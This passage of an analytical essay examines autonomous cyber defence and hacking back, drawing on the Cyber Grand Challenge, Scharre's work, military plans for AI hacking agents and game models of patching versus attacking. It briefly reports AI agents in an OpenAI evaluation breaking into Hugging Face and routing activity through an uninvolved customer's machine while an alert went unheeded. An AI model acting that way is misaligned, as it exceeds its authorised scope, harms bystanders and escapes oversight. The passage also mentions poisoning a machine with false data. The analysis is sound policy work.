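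Brumley, who led the Mayhem team, called this kind of attack "counter-autonomy" in an interview for Scharre (2018), *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. He compared it to poker, where "you play the opponent". His team had developed a working patch with a hidden attack on a common analysis tool, meant to hit anyone who examined the patch, but did not use it in the contest. Brumley also imagined a slower attack, in which one machine feeds another false data until it learns the wrong lessons. Rubeus's honeybug shows that traps set by opponents can work against machines.

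Brittleness is a particular problem for military defenders. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, expects them to operate where poor connections and safety rules restrict retraining, against opponents with the resources to invent new attacks. If a defender has learned to beat only the attackers it trained against, a company might correct it within days, while a ship might have to keep using it for the rest of its voyage.

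None of this proves that a person would do better. Dotterrer and colleagues write that checking every action removes the benefit of speed, while checking too rarely lets errors accumulate. Too much explanation can also overload the person checking. Approval helps only if the approver understands what is happening. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the evaluation that later led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but let the evaluation continue.

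Owners can also limit a machine without approving each action. CSET recommends that the machine record its decisions and reasons, show operators what is going on, and let them redirect or stop it. These measures suit patching and isolation fairly well, because people can review the records afterwards and reverse many mistakes. They don't help much once a strike has hit the wrong computer.

### Striking back and the fear of a flash cyberwar

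The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons exempted cyberweapons because, according to Scharre, who helped write it, including them would have made agreement much harder. This left officials without a shared position. Tousley, an official Scharre interviewed, saw a role for autonomy only in defence. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was willing to let a machine launch a counterattack in some cases, and compared this to Aegis, the Navy's automated defence system.

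Work reasoned that in such cases "all of the people who are coming at you are bad guys". That is plausible for incoming missiles but often false for hostile network traffic, since attackers commonly work through hijacked computers. OpenAI's agents sent part of their activity through a machine rented by an uninvolved customer. Work recognised that a counterattack could go wrong, and imagined one that accidentally brings down an aircraft, but he trusted automated safeguards and human oversight to manage the risk.

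Scharre is more worried, and distinguishes automating an action from delegating the decision to take it. When the FBI took down a network of hijacked computers called Coreflood, it redirected them to servers that automatically sent the malicious software a command to stop. People had decided on that operation, but with automated "hacking back", the machine would also decide whether to counterattack. Scharre argues that if two states gave machines that power, they could escalate almost instantly. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to stop a crash that develops too fast for people, but he points out that nobody can pause a war in the same way. He repeated the comparison with financial markets in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

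Scharre describes the Cyber Grand Challenge at length, but his argument that a flash cyberwar could happen rests mainly on the stock market. The contest couldn't have supplied the evidence, because its rules divided play into rounds of at least five minutes. A calm final under those rules doesn't show whether faster exchanges would escalate, and neither would a violent one.

The later matches between language-model agents had no such brake within a round, and they suggest that an exchange in which machines must find new flaws would take longer than "the blink of an eye". CyberArena's quickest model typically needed 2.3 minutes for its first patch. A counterattack within milliseconds would have to use an exploit prepared in advance and a target chosen by a fixed rule. But escalation over several minutes would still leave a government almost no time to consult anyone.

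Scharre found no publicly known case of automated hacking back, but armed forces have considered giving machines more freedom to attack. The Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the human hacker* describes IKE, a US military system that estimates an attack's chance of success as a percentage. If the odds were high, commanders could let the attack proceed without further human intervention, though nobody was yet using IKE that way. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that documents obtained by The Intercept show the Army trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. These plans concern attacks in general, but the same agents could carry out a counterattack if someone authorised it.

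Scharre quotes an argument for autonomous cyber weapons from the legal writer Eric Messinger, who thinks that developing them "may well be unavoidable" because attackers will need autonomy to get past automated defences. If he is right, authorising machines only to defend could still push an opponent towards autonomous attack. The contests can't test this, because their organisers set each side's level of autonomy in advance.

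Governments still have few rules for automated cyber responses. Dotterrer and colleagues write that US executive orders have encouraged the use of AI in cyber operations without creating new policies, laws or authorities for it. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, which examines energy networks, finds that existing rules lack safeguards for automated defences whose effects cross borders or lead to escalation. The CSET report avoids much of the problem by confining its agents to their owner's network. This restriction is the sounder starting point because nothing in the contests supports authorising a machine to retaliate.

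### From contests to states

Bao and colleagues designed their model of attacking and patching for conflict between states, then applied it to the 2016 final. One of their examples is the US National Security Agency, which said it disclosed 91 per cent of the previously unknown flaws it found. Before deciding whether to disclose a flaw, its analysts considered the danger of leaving it unpatched and the chance that someone else would find or exploit it. The machines in the final had to make a similar choice between using a flaw and fixing it, which might be a reason to treat the contest as a small model of conflict between states.

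The final differed greatly from the situation a government faces, however. Any attack in the final came from one of six known rivals and signalled nothing, because everyone had entered in order to attack. A government that discovers an intrusion may not know who is responsible, or whether it is espionage, preparation for war, a crime or an accident. Dotterrer and colleagues note that no current benchmark tries to measure how an agent weighs an operation's benefit against the risk of being identified, or how it judges when a tool is worth exposing.

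The final also ended the day it began, so the machines had no further dealings with rivals they had attacked. In Bao and colleagues' example, players were more aggressive when the game was short. Conflicts between states have no agreed end, and any damage to power stations or to trust between the states remains after an attack.

Governments also have more ways to show restraint than the contest machines did. A machine could hold back only by giving up a chance to score, whereas a government can ask for an explanation, protest in public, impose sanctions or wait for better evidence, and it may gain allies by doing so. Prizes also depended on rank, so one team could rise only if another fell. Bao and colleagues' model is also zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game no outcome is bad for both sides. Neither the contest nor the model can therefore show how states would avoid, or end up in, a war that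 neither wanted.

The best reply is that some of the mechanisms come from how software works, regardless of who is involved. Taking a server down to patch it interrupts its users whether the attacker is a student project or a foreign army. Ricochet attacks and patch-based exploit generation would also work for either attacker.

This reply holds best for the losses that responding causes. In 2016 a team that patched lost one round of under six minutes, while Bao and colleagues note that a large organisation may need days or months to patch all its machines. Losses outside the contest are bigger and harder to measure, but an owner can compare them with the expected damage from an attack in much the same way, without knowing the attacker's name or motives.

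Exploit reuse carries over less completely. Bao and colleagues cite a method for automatically replacing the attacker's code in a captured exploit with the victim's own, so a state that uses an exploit should expect to lose exclusive control of it. That may not deter the attack. Their model has two players, so the victim always knows where to send a captured exploit. A state that can't identify its attacker might never return the exploit, or might use it against a third country. Their model also assumes that nobody patches in secret, which is reasonable for software that millions of people update. But a government might quietly protect a few critical systems before attacking and have less to fear from reuse.

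Even where a mechanism carries over, its effect depends on numbers that the contests don't supply. In Bao and colleagues' peaceful example, doubling the time one player needs to patch makes the other attack. Applying the model to two real governments would require estimates of how quickly each finds flaws, captures attacks and repairs its systems. Bao and colleagues suggest estimating how quickly each finds flaws from research on how often people independently rediscover the same flaw. They also acknowledge that their model omits the good reputation a state might earn by disclosing a flaw, which would make restraint more attractive than their results suggest.
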